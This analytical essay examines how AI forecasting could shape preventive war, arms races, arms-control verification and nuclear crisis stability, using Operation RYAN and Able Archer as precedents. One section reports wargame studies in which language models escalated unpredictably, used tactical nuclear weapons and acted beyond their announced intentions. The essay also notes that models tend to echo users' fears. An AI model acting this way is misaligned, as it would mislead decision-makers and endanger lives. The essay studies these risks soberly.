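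Governments would resort to sabotage on weaker forecasts than they would need for war, because sabotage does them less harm. Suppose A can stop the power shift in the two-decade example by sabotage, but would lose 0.1 from retaliation. A would lose 0.7 from the shift, so sabotage is worthwhile once the shift is more than about 14 percent likely, compared with 43 percent for war. Even if sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would be 29 percent. Mistaken sabotage would do less harm than a mistaken war, unless the victim's retaliation led to war.

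Forecasts would also affect when governments act. In a model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, a strong state receives uncertain evidence of a rival's weapons programme, and the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's AI project is one year or five years from success has to prepare for one year. If it had a trustworthy forecast of five years, it could wait, and the project might fail in the meantime. An equally trustworthy forecast of six months would give it a deadline for an attack.

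In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technology theorist Eric Drexler argues that uncertainty makes an AI arms race relatively safe. Governments do not know which research methods will work, what their rivals have stolen or how new weapons will perform in battle. Since nobody can be confident of winning, cooperation looks better than a bid for dominance. If it became clear who would win, the losing side might take extreme measures, such as setting off a nuclear explosion high above the sea near a rival's coast, which could destroy electronics hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone.

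Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want rivals to know more about each other's projects, through espionage and inspections, so that they do not attack data centres that only run consumer services. This knowledge should calm a government if it shows that a rival is keeping to agreed limits, but not if it shows that the rival is about to win. Delaney thinks transparency would probably reduce the risk of war but accepts that it could backfire for this reason.

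All these arguments assume that governments would see advanced AI as a threat to their survival. One reader of Delaney's essay put the chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage below 10 percent, mainly because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate is so hard. Another expected AI to look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses arriving gradually, more like computers than the atomic bomb. If so, an attack may never seem urgent. AI progress has also been hard to predict, so governments may have good reason to doubt a forecast that a rival is about to win. They might still act on it if they thought that they had little to lose from sabotage and that defeat would be permanent.

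### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

States in an arms race may also cause a disaster by neglecting safety, even if they never attack each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

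If each team knows the other's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the other team can draw level only by abandoning safety, which would gain it nothing. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

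The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams. Bitter rivals consider the other team's success as bad as a disaster, while moderate rivals consider it half as good as their own. Capability ranges from 0 to 2 for bitter rivals and from 0 to 1 for moderate ones.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, bitter rivals | Risk of disaster, moderate rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
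| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Whether the rivals are bitter or moderate, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners will win and so take fewer risks. If teams already know their own capability, also knowing their rival's makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous but a race between moderate ones safer. In general, Armstrong and colleagues find that this extra knowledge can help when enmity is low and differences in capability are small.

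Their model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning. When m is 6, it gives 95 percent.

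When luck matters enough, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge even for bitter rivals. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to justify the risk, and the calming effect of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. Watching each other may therefore make states safer early in a race, when nobody knows which methods will work, and less safe near the end. States that don't know even their own capabilities are still at least as safe as states that each know only their own, so a forecaster that informed a government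 only about its own prospects would not help.

The American missile build-up shows how a bad forecast can accelerate a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how private information can make the side that is behind take risks. But learning the truth did not stop the build-up, and the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. They use Sputnik, the satellite the Soviets launched in October 1957, to show the danger of public information. The launch revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to put up its own satellite within four months.

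A wide gap may not be stabilising either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of this work, report that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. None of these race models lets the laggard attack the leader, but a rival that stops racing because the lead is too wide could start a preventive war instead.

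### Predicting who will cheat on an arms agreement

Governments could escape some of these races by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each fears the other will cheat. A forecaster could help by detecting secret weapons programmes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a condition for when detection is good enough.

Suppose a secret programme costs 0.2 a year, has a 10 percent chance of success each year and would be worth 8 to the cheater if it succeeded. A year of cheating brings an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The cheater also risks losing the benefits of the agreement, worth 2, if it succeeds and reveals its new weapon or if its rival detects the programme first. If the chance of detection is 10 percent a year, the expected loss is 0.38, so cheating is worthwhile. At 30 percent, the loss is 0.74 and the agreement holds. Cheating stops being worthwhile when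 the chance of detection reaches about 22 percent, so the forecaster does not have to be superhuman to deter it.

Inspections can provide this level of detection, but Coe and Vaynman argue that being inspected also exposes a state to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons also learns where the base is and how well its owner defends it. If a state has to reveal this much to prove it is complying, it may reasonably prefer an arms race.

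Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement limited large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that the superpowers could monitor without entering each other's territory.

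A forecaster that relied on satellites and public records could make more such agreements possible. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that agreements become likelier when states can detect more without the other side's consent, because the agreement then exposes nothing new. But agreements become less likely when a technology reveals more in each inspection or when its owner cannot show how it works. Both conditions might apply to an AI forecaster. A government that would accept an inspector with a notebook may refuse one whose photographs go into a system that can infer the government's war plans.

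Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to solve this problem as well. An AI inspector could examine code inside a rival's data centre and report only whether the project complied with the agreement. Each side would have to trust that the inspector could not pass on anything else and that the other side had not tampered with it.

Forecasters might also mistake fear of espionage for evidence of cheating. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Because of this obstruction, inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the invasion in 2003. A forecaster trained on past cases might well have treated the obstruction as a sign of a secret programme. To avoid that mistake,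 it would have had to estimate how much Saddam feared a coup.

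## The case that the danger is misplaced trust in forecasts

A forecaster that mistook Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup for a secret weapons programme would do harm only if a government believed its forecast. Some critics of AI in national security therefore worry less about superhuman forecasts than about mediocre ones that leaders treat as superhuman. The closest precedent for this misplaced trust is a Soviet attempt to predict nuclear war.

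### Operation RYAN

In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers not to miss an enemy's "preparations for a nuclear strike". He repeated the order in May in front of Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published both speeches from KGB files in Ukraine. The programme that followed became known as RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

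RYAN's planners assumed that a country could not prepare for nuclear war without departing from its peacetime routines. A February 1983 directive gave KGB stations abroad twenty tasks. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that the KGB and its East German counterpart, the Stasi, later worked from a catalogue of 292 indicators, which included activity in the White House parking lot.

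Some of these indicators were sensible. The watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war, for example. But an indicator is useful only if it is more common before an attack than in peacetime, and nobody had observed the weeks before a nuclear attack between superpowers. Fischer suggests the planners may have reused lessons from Germany's surprise invasion in 1941. They also seem to have assumed that NATO would prepare for war as the Soviet bloc would, by stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle.

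With so many indicators, some will look abnormal by chance. If each of the 292 had a 5 percent chance of looking abnormal in an ordinary month, about 15 would do so every month. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and it is unclear whether anyone had decided how many abnormal indicators would amount to a warning.

### A computer score for the balance of power

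RYAN also had a computer model. The fullest description is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The KGB developed the model in the 1970s and began using it in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, reportedly received monthly results.

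The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and they considered 40 the critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

If the model's figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. One passage in the review, from a source that is still secret, adds that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had planned for this, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

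The score could have been roughly right about Soviet decline and still have been a bad forecast of war. The Soviet Union was falling behind, and it collapsed in 1991. The KGB's analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack, but they could not test that assumption by adding up economic and military data. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. More accurate data on Soviet industry would have made the score a better measure of Soviet decline, but no better at predicting whether the United States would decide to attack.

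The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model seemed to turn a confusing question into a scientific measurement. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes an earlier example. In 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, and the estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Fischer compares the estimate to a long-range weather forecast and the Politburo's response to a full hurricane alert.

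### Reports written to satisfy Moscow

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. At the London station, none of the political officers who worked on it believed an American surprise attack was close, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. Yet to satisfy Moscow's demands, the station sent alarming reports about Western military preparations.

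Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Similar reports from several capitals could look like independent confirmation, although the officers were all answering the same questions from Moscow.

Language models could create a similar problem because they tend to give answers that fit users' existing beliefs. An official who keeps asking for signs of an attack may receive a longer and more persuasive list each time. The official might also trust the list more than a report from a junior officer, because a machine has no career to protect.

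### The Able Archer exercise

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise introduced new release procedures and a simulated move of forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft also left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

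Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe. Soviet planners had long thought that NATO might use a training exercise to hide preparations for an attack, and their own plans for a pre-emptive attack on NATO began the same way.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet response was unparalleled in scale. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November the KGB told its stations in Western Europe to report on an alert at American bases, but there was no alert. The bases had tightened security after a bombing killed US marines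 in Beirut in October, and Soviet intelligence may have mistaken this for an alert.

American officers in Europe noticed some of this activity but did not raise their own readiness. The Soviet alert ended on 11 November, along with the exercise. The board thought the officers had decided correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that the Soviets might fear an attack.

### How near war was

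Historians disagree about whether Able Archer almost caused a nuclear war. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and concluded that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike. The National Security Archive also argues that the fear was real and reached the Politburo. Eight days after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression.

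Miles makes the strongest case against a near miss in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on archives across the former Soviet bloc. Miles argues that RYAN was little more than a research and development project in 1983, so it could not have set off a crisis. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The Politburo records that historians have seen do not mention Able Archer, and several senior Soviet officials later denied fearing an imminent attack.

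The National Security Archive replies that Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was governing from a hospital bed, so his most important discussions would not have appeared in Politburo minutes. But its own evidence suggests that commanders stayed calm. Viktor Yesin, who helped direct Soviet missile forces during the exercise, recalled that they went on combat alert but did not come close to launching. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise, though they could not fully rule out a strike.

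RYAN seems to have been partly working. In October 1983 a senior KGB official told the Stasi that some officers abroad were reporting every two weeks. But the Stasi did not begin collecting in earnest until 1985, and according to its files, the two services had software problems that they apparently never solved. The board's account of the computer also relies on sources that are still secret, so the model may have been less capable than it sounds.

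There is therefore good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack, but only weak evidence that they nearly launched one. The National Security Archive itself says there is no evidence that a launch was imminent. But intelligence the United States released in 2021 suggests that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. An accident at one of their bases could have been dangerous even if nobody in Moscow wanted war.

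RYAN is better evidence of how a forecasting system can go wrong than of leaders obeying one. The KGB created RYAN because it feared the United States, and RYAN's reports probably increased that fear, but nobody has shown that the system brought Soviet leaders close to an attack they would not otherwise have considered.

### American confidence that the fear was false

American analysts put too much trust in a reassuring forecast. In May and August 1984, they told President Reagan they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Yet in the May estimate they admitted knowing too little about what those leaders were thinking. The analysts interpreted Soviet talk of war mainly as propaganda against the new missiles.

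In June the CIA's director, William Casey, sent the president a different assessment. Casey pointed out that some Soviet measures, such as ending the army's help with the harvest, required sacrifices that a government was unlikely to make just for show. Reagan called the events "really scary", according to his former national security adviser.

The board wanted future estimates to put figures on how likely each plausible explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose a rival's talk of war has an 80 percent chance of being propaganda and a 20 percent chance of reflecting genuine fear. Going ahead with a provocative exercise would bring a loss of 100 if the fear is genuine, and toning the exercise down would bring a loss of 5 if the talk is propaganda. The expected loss is then 20 from going ahead and 4 from toning it down. Toning it down is the better choice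 whenever the chance of genuine fear is above about 5 percent. An AI forecaster could supply the probabilities, but a government that asked only for the most likely explanation would still make the wrong decision.

### Synthetic foresight

Generative AI can write detailed stories about the future as well as estimate probabilities. It might show a president how a blockade could turn into a nuclear war, with maps, timelines and an adversary's imagined deliberations. "Synthetic foresight" is a recent term for AI-generated scenarios like this. The danger is that leaders will confuse a scenario, which explores something that could happen, with a forecast, which estimates how likely it is.

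Leaders may come to see unlikely escalation as normal. Suppose a military staff asks for 1,000 simulated versions of a crisis over Taiwan, and 10 end in nuclear war. If the simulator is accurate, the chance of nuclear war is about 1 percent. But planners may spend most of their time on those 10 cases because they are the worst, and after months of briefings nuclear war may seem much more likely than it is. Plans and alert procedures written for those cases could outlast the crisis.

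This can happen even if the simulator is perfectly accurate, because the mistake is in how people use its output. Showing an accurate probability beside each story would help, though it might not fully offset the effect of seeing the same disaster repeatedly. An inaccurate simulator would make the problem worse. Writing about war covers escalation much more than crises that ended quietly, so a model trained on it may produce too many disasters. But simulated disasters are sometimes useful, because human analysts often avoid predicting unlikely catastrophes, knowing that such predictions are usually wrong. This reluctance contributed to the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor.

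A second fear is that AI systems will read ambiguous acts as hostile. After the United States bombed Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but a system that sorted events into "aggressive" and "peaceful" might have recorded only a missile attack.

Accurate forecasts would largely solve this problem. To estimate well whether Iran was likely to strike again, a forecaster would have to recognise restraint. Some mistakes would remain, because attacks that an accurate forecaster puts at 80 percent fail to occur one time in five. A label such as "hostile intent: high confidence" would hide that uncertainty from decision-makers.

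Leaders may also place too much trust in agreement between systems. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and an AI system is nine times as likely to issue a warning if the rival is preparing one than if it is not. One warning raises the chance to 50 percent. A second warning, from an equally accurate system whose errors are independent of the first's, raises it to 90 percent. But if both systems learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 50 percent after the second warning.

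### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Self-fulfilling forecasts are a more fundamental problem, because a forecast can cause a war and still be accurate. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking if a government keeps its forces at normal readiness, but a 60 percent chance if the government puts them on alert, because the rival would think the government was preparing to attack. Suppose also that the government puts them on alert whenever its forecaster puts the risk above 30 percent.

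If the forecaster gives a probability of 5 percent, the forces stay as they are and the forecast is correct. If it gives 60 percent, the government goes on alert and that forecast is also correct. Over many such crises, a forecaster that always gave 60 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but there would be twelve times as many wars as if it had always given 5 percent.

Brier scores would not reliably expose the problem. When a forecast matches the true probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p). Here the calm forecast scores 0.0475 and the alarming one scores 0.24, which is worse. But if an alert made an attack 98 percent likely, the alarming forecast would score 0.0196, which is better than the calm one. A company that trained its system only to minimise Brier scores in such crises would therefore reward it for making forecasts that cause wars.

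A forecasting system's track record becomes harder to interpret once leaders act on its forecasts. A forecast of war can look correct because it provoked the war, or look like a false alarm because it led a government to reassure its rival and prevent one. Public tournaments largely avoid this problem because contestants' forecasts rarely affect the events in question. A system could therefore earn trust in tournaments and then lose or keep it for the wrong reasons when governments use it.

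The best remedy is for a government to ask for two probabilities of attack, one if it goes on alert and one if it does not. In the example, these would be 60 and 5 percent, and the case for restraint would be obvious.

Such conditional forecasts are harder to learn from history, because each crisis shows only what followed the choice the government made. Governments also tend to go on alert when they expect trouble. Past alerts might therefore have preceded many attacks without causing any of them, and a forecaster trained on those cases would have to separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the danger that prompted it.

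### Do people defer to machines?

All these dangers are greater if leaders accept a machine's forecasts. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have observed it in aviation and medicine, where people have acted on false alarms and missed problems that the computer did not flag. Erskine and Miller expect language models to strengthen the tendency, because their fluent answers read like careful human judgement. They also warn that leaders may find it convenient to blame a machine for a war.

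Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from a human or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

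If leaders behave the same way, the riskiest time may be when they have used AI enough to be impressed by it but not enough to have seen it fail. But the participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging whether a rival will attack. Presidents also have advisers who can challenge an AI's forecast, though Soviet officers' doubts about RYAN did little to stop it.

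Experienced people may also become too cautious. In a 2024 Taiwan crisis exercise hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasons for an AI system's recommendations. Such a delay could prevent a mistaken strike, but it could also leave forces exposed to a real attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes an early experiment on how AI systems themselves behave in crises. Eight copies of a language model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them with no conflict under way. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were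 hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move before choosing what to announce and what to do. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in or withdraw.

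The models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs but could still mispredict each other's actions. At low levels of conflict, Claude usually did what it announced. As the crisis escalated, it often went further than it announced, and its opponents were slow to adjust. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games with no time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A forecaster that learned from either model's earlier behaviour would have made its largest errors when the stakes were highest.

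Better mutual understanding did not always make the games safer either. When both sides found each other's threats believable, conflict tended to speed up, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than concessions. This is some evidence that accurate expectations can make a crisis worse, though all the players were machines.

Neither experiment shows how an AI adviser would affect a human leader. The models made the decisions themselves, no real lives were at stake, and a model may use nuclear weapons in a game because it knows the war isn't real. Neither study had people play the same games for comparison. A system that escalates when it acts as president might still give accurate probabilities when someone asks it only for a forecast.

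### Advice that restrains leaders

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, think AI could make leaders more careful in a nuclear crisis. An AI adviser that feels no fear or anger could help a president see events from the other side's point of view and find ways to back down. In 1983 it might have pointed out to Moscow that the Beirut bombing explained the extra security at American bases, or warned Washington that its exercise looked like preparation for an attack.

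The evidence for this is still thin. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used AI tools to clarify what was happening at Pakistani bases, which reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. But helping analysts interpret current events is different from persuading a leader to show restraint. The Carnegie exercise suggests that AI advice can slow decisions, but not that it improves them.

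The danger would depend largely on what leaders asked for. RYAN's officers had orders to look for signs of an attack, not for innocent explanations. A government could require its AI adviser to give the best peaceful explanation of every alarming event and to say what evidence would distinguish it from a hostile one. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO, said his handlers asked him during Able Archer whether an attack was coming, and that he told them he saw no preparations for one. If his account is right, asking someone who was free to answer no may have done more to calm Moscow than the rest of RYAN's reporting.

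## The case that little will change

Sceptics expect AI forecasters to have little more effect on war and peace than RYAN seems to have had. Some think human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. Others accept that AI may predict much better than people but doubt that this will change how often governments fight. They argue that decisions about war depend on values as well as predictions, that governments will still be surprised, and that the threat of nuclear retaliation will deter attackers however much they know.

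### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes prediction easier and human judgement more valuable. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph and estimating the chance of an invasion. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A computer may put the chance of rain at 40 percent, but someone still has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

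Their reasoning comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and when prediction gets easier, organisations need more good data and clear goals to use with it. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they expect machines to take over tasks that have both, such as much of military logistics. Strategy and command usually have neither, so people should keep the advantage there. An enemy facing a good predictor also has reason to change the problem, such as by feeding it false data or turning allies and voters against the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with more AI to be longer and less decisive.

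Suppose a forecaster estimates a 30 percent chance that a rival will seize an island, and sending a fleet would prevent the seizure at a cost of 10. A government that values the island at 100 will send the fleet whenever the chance is above 10 percent. A government that values it at 20 will send the fleet only if the chance is above 50 percent. If a better forecaster raises the estimate to 40 percent, neither government changes its decision.

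But if the better forecaster put the chance at 5 percent or 60 percent, one of the two governments would change its mind. In the earlier examples of demands, seizures and first strikes, better forecasts alone changed how often governments fought, even though their values stayed the same. Readily available forecasts could even increase the effect of a leader's values, because a leader who wants to conquer a weak neighbour gains a lot from knowing which neighbour is weak.

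A government's rivals can also try to predict its judgement. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a summary of the 2022 study, treats the aims, resolve and risk tolerance of leaders such as Vladimir Putin as matters that only humans can determine. However, an AI forecaster would only have to estimate what Putin was likely to do, not determine his aims.

The claim that war offers too little data has also weakened since 2020. Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind systems that learn a task from many examples of it. Language models now roughly match the best human forecasters on public questions about political events with few close precedents.

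Machines may take on some of the judgement too. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would favour military intervention, and found a remarkably consistent pattern across models and scenarios. This consistency does not necessarily mean the models' answers are wise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expects people to stay involved in strategic decisions even if AI becomes extremely capable. But a forecast may still change what a leader decides, even if the leader has the final say.

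### Unknown change or little change?

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) uses the bargaining model to examine how military AI in general would affect war. The model's four main components are the power to win, the costs of fighting, what each side demands, and uncertainty about these. AI could affect all of them at once.

If AI makes a state stronger and its rival knows this, the rival should concede more, so coercion becomes more likely and war less likely. But many uses of military AI depend on stealth and surprise. A state cannot reveal them without helping its rival counter them, but hiding them leads to miscalculation.

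AI could also raise or lower the losses from war. In the original bargaining example, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and any split that gave A 0.5–0.7 was better than war for both. If robots replaced soldiers and halved both sides' losses, that range would shrink to 0.55–0.65. If AI made weapons more destructive and doubled the losses, the range would grow to 0.4–0.8. Fighting with machines may also make a state look less resolute, because its opponent cannot tell whether it would accept human casualties.

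AI can change demands by giving states new things to fight over. For example, Taiwan's chip factories may make the island more important to the United States. Lindsay concludes that the overall effect is indeterminate, and that the future will probably look much like the past, "full of violence, exploitation, manipulation, and confusion".

An effect of unknown direction can still be large. Suppose a crisis has a 50 percent chance of ending in war, and each of the four factors is equally likely to raise or lower that chance by 10 percentage points, independently of the others. The average change is zero, but the effects cancel out in only 6 of the 16 combinations. In the other 10, the chance of war changes by at least 20 points. Lindsay's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions about AI and war, but it supports the claim that the effect is unknown much better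 than the claim that it will be small.

History gives more direct support for small effects. Lindsay notes that the United States failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite its technology. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cyberattacks have caused extensive damage but achieved few strategic objectives, possibly because the major rivals wanted to avoid escalation while cyber weapons were developing. If so, the record does not show that the weapons were useless, and a forecast that a rival was about to attack could weaken governments' restraint.

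### Why surprise may persist

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not end strategic surprise. He expects surprise to persist because of missing and corrupted data, deception, and leaders who misread or politicise intelligence.

Brenner's *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example of missing data. The United States went 38 days in 1962 without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba because of a political disagreement about the risks. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner thinks a system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake.

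An AI forecaster could avoid treating a lack of photographs as evidence that there were no missiles in Cuba, but it could not supply the photographs that the missing flights would have taken. Suppose the chance of missiles was 10 percent before any search, and a flight would find them nine times in ten if they were there. A flight that found nothing would lower the chance to about 1 percent. If there was no flight, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

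Sometimes leaders have the evidence and reject it. In late September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria was preparing for war. Israel also had ample evidence that Egypt intended to cross the Suez Canal, but its chief of military intelligence was certain Egypt would not dare. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and Israel did not order a large call-up of its reserves until that morning.

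If leaders ignore most correct warnings, better forecasts will prevent few surprises. Suppose 100 attacks are coming and leaders act on only a third of correct warnings. A forecaster that detects 90 of the attacks instead of 60 would then reduce the number of surprises from 80 to 70. If leaders acted on four-fifths of correct warnings, the same improvement would reduce the number from 52 to 28. A forecaster with a long public record might persuade leaders more often than a single king or analyst could.

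Rivals will also react to forecasts. Brenner points out that a government, unlike the weather, can change its plan if it learns the plan has leaked. Governments will use competing AI systems, which will often disagree. An attacker may even benefit from a defender's confidence, because a defender that thinks an attack would be too risky for the enemy to try prepares less, which makes the attack less risky.

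These are good reasons to expect some surprises, but governments can behave very differently even if surprises only become less frequent. Brenner accepts that a few more hours or days of warning would be valuable. In the earlier first-strike example, cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.3 percent of quiet weeks was enough to make a vulnerable government act on alarms it would otherwise have ignored.

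Leaders who reject unwelcome warnings still accept some forecasts. Brenner says President Trump was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. A leader with that belief might dismiss a forecast that the government would survive but welcome one that it would soon fall. Forecasts could then encourage wars without preventing any.

### The weapons that survive

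A government that could predict its rival's every decision would still face its rival's missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so if just one submarine escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

An attacker therefore needs near-perfect reliability. Suppose it has to destroy 6 submarines and 60 mobile launchers, and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 66 is only about 52 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it rises to about 94 percent, which still leaves a 6 percent chance that at least one survives to retaliate. The attacker could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, and a single unnoticed flaw could affect many of its weapons.

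The defender can also make the search harder with simple tools, such as netting hung over roads, fake launchers and recordings of submarines played underwater. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a co-author of RAND's 2018 study, thinks AI may help hiders more than seekers by acting as a "fog of war machine".

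States do not always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never came close to being able to destroy all of them and every other Soviet weapon in one attack.

Specialists disagree about whether a first strike has to destroy all of the enemy's weapons to be worthwhile. Most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be of little use, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But US policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders take that view, the prospect of even partial success makes striking first more attractive, and a less certain forecast of attack could justify it.

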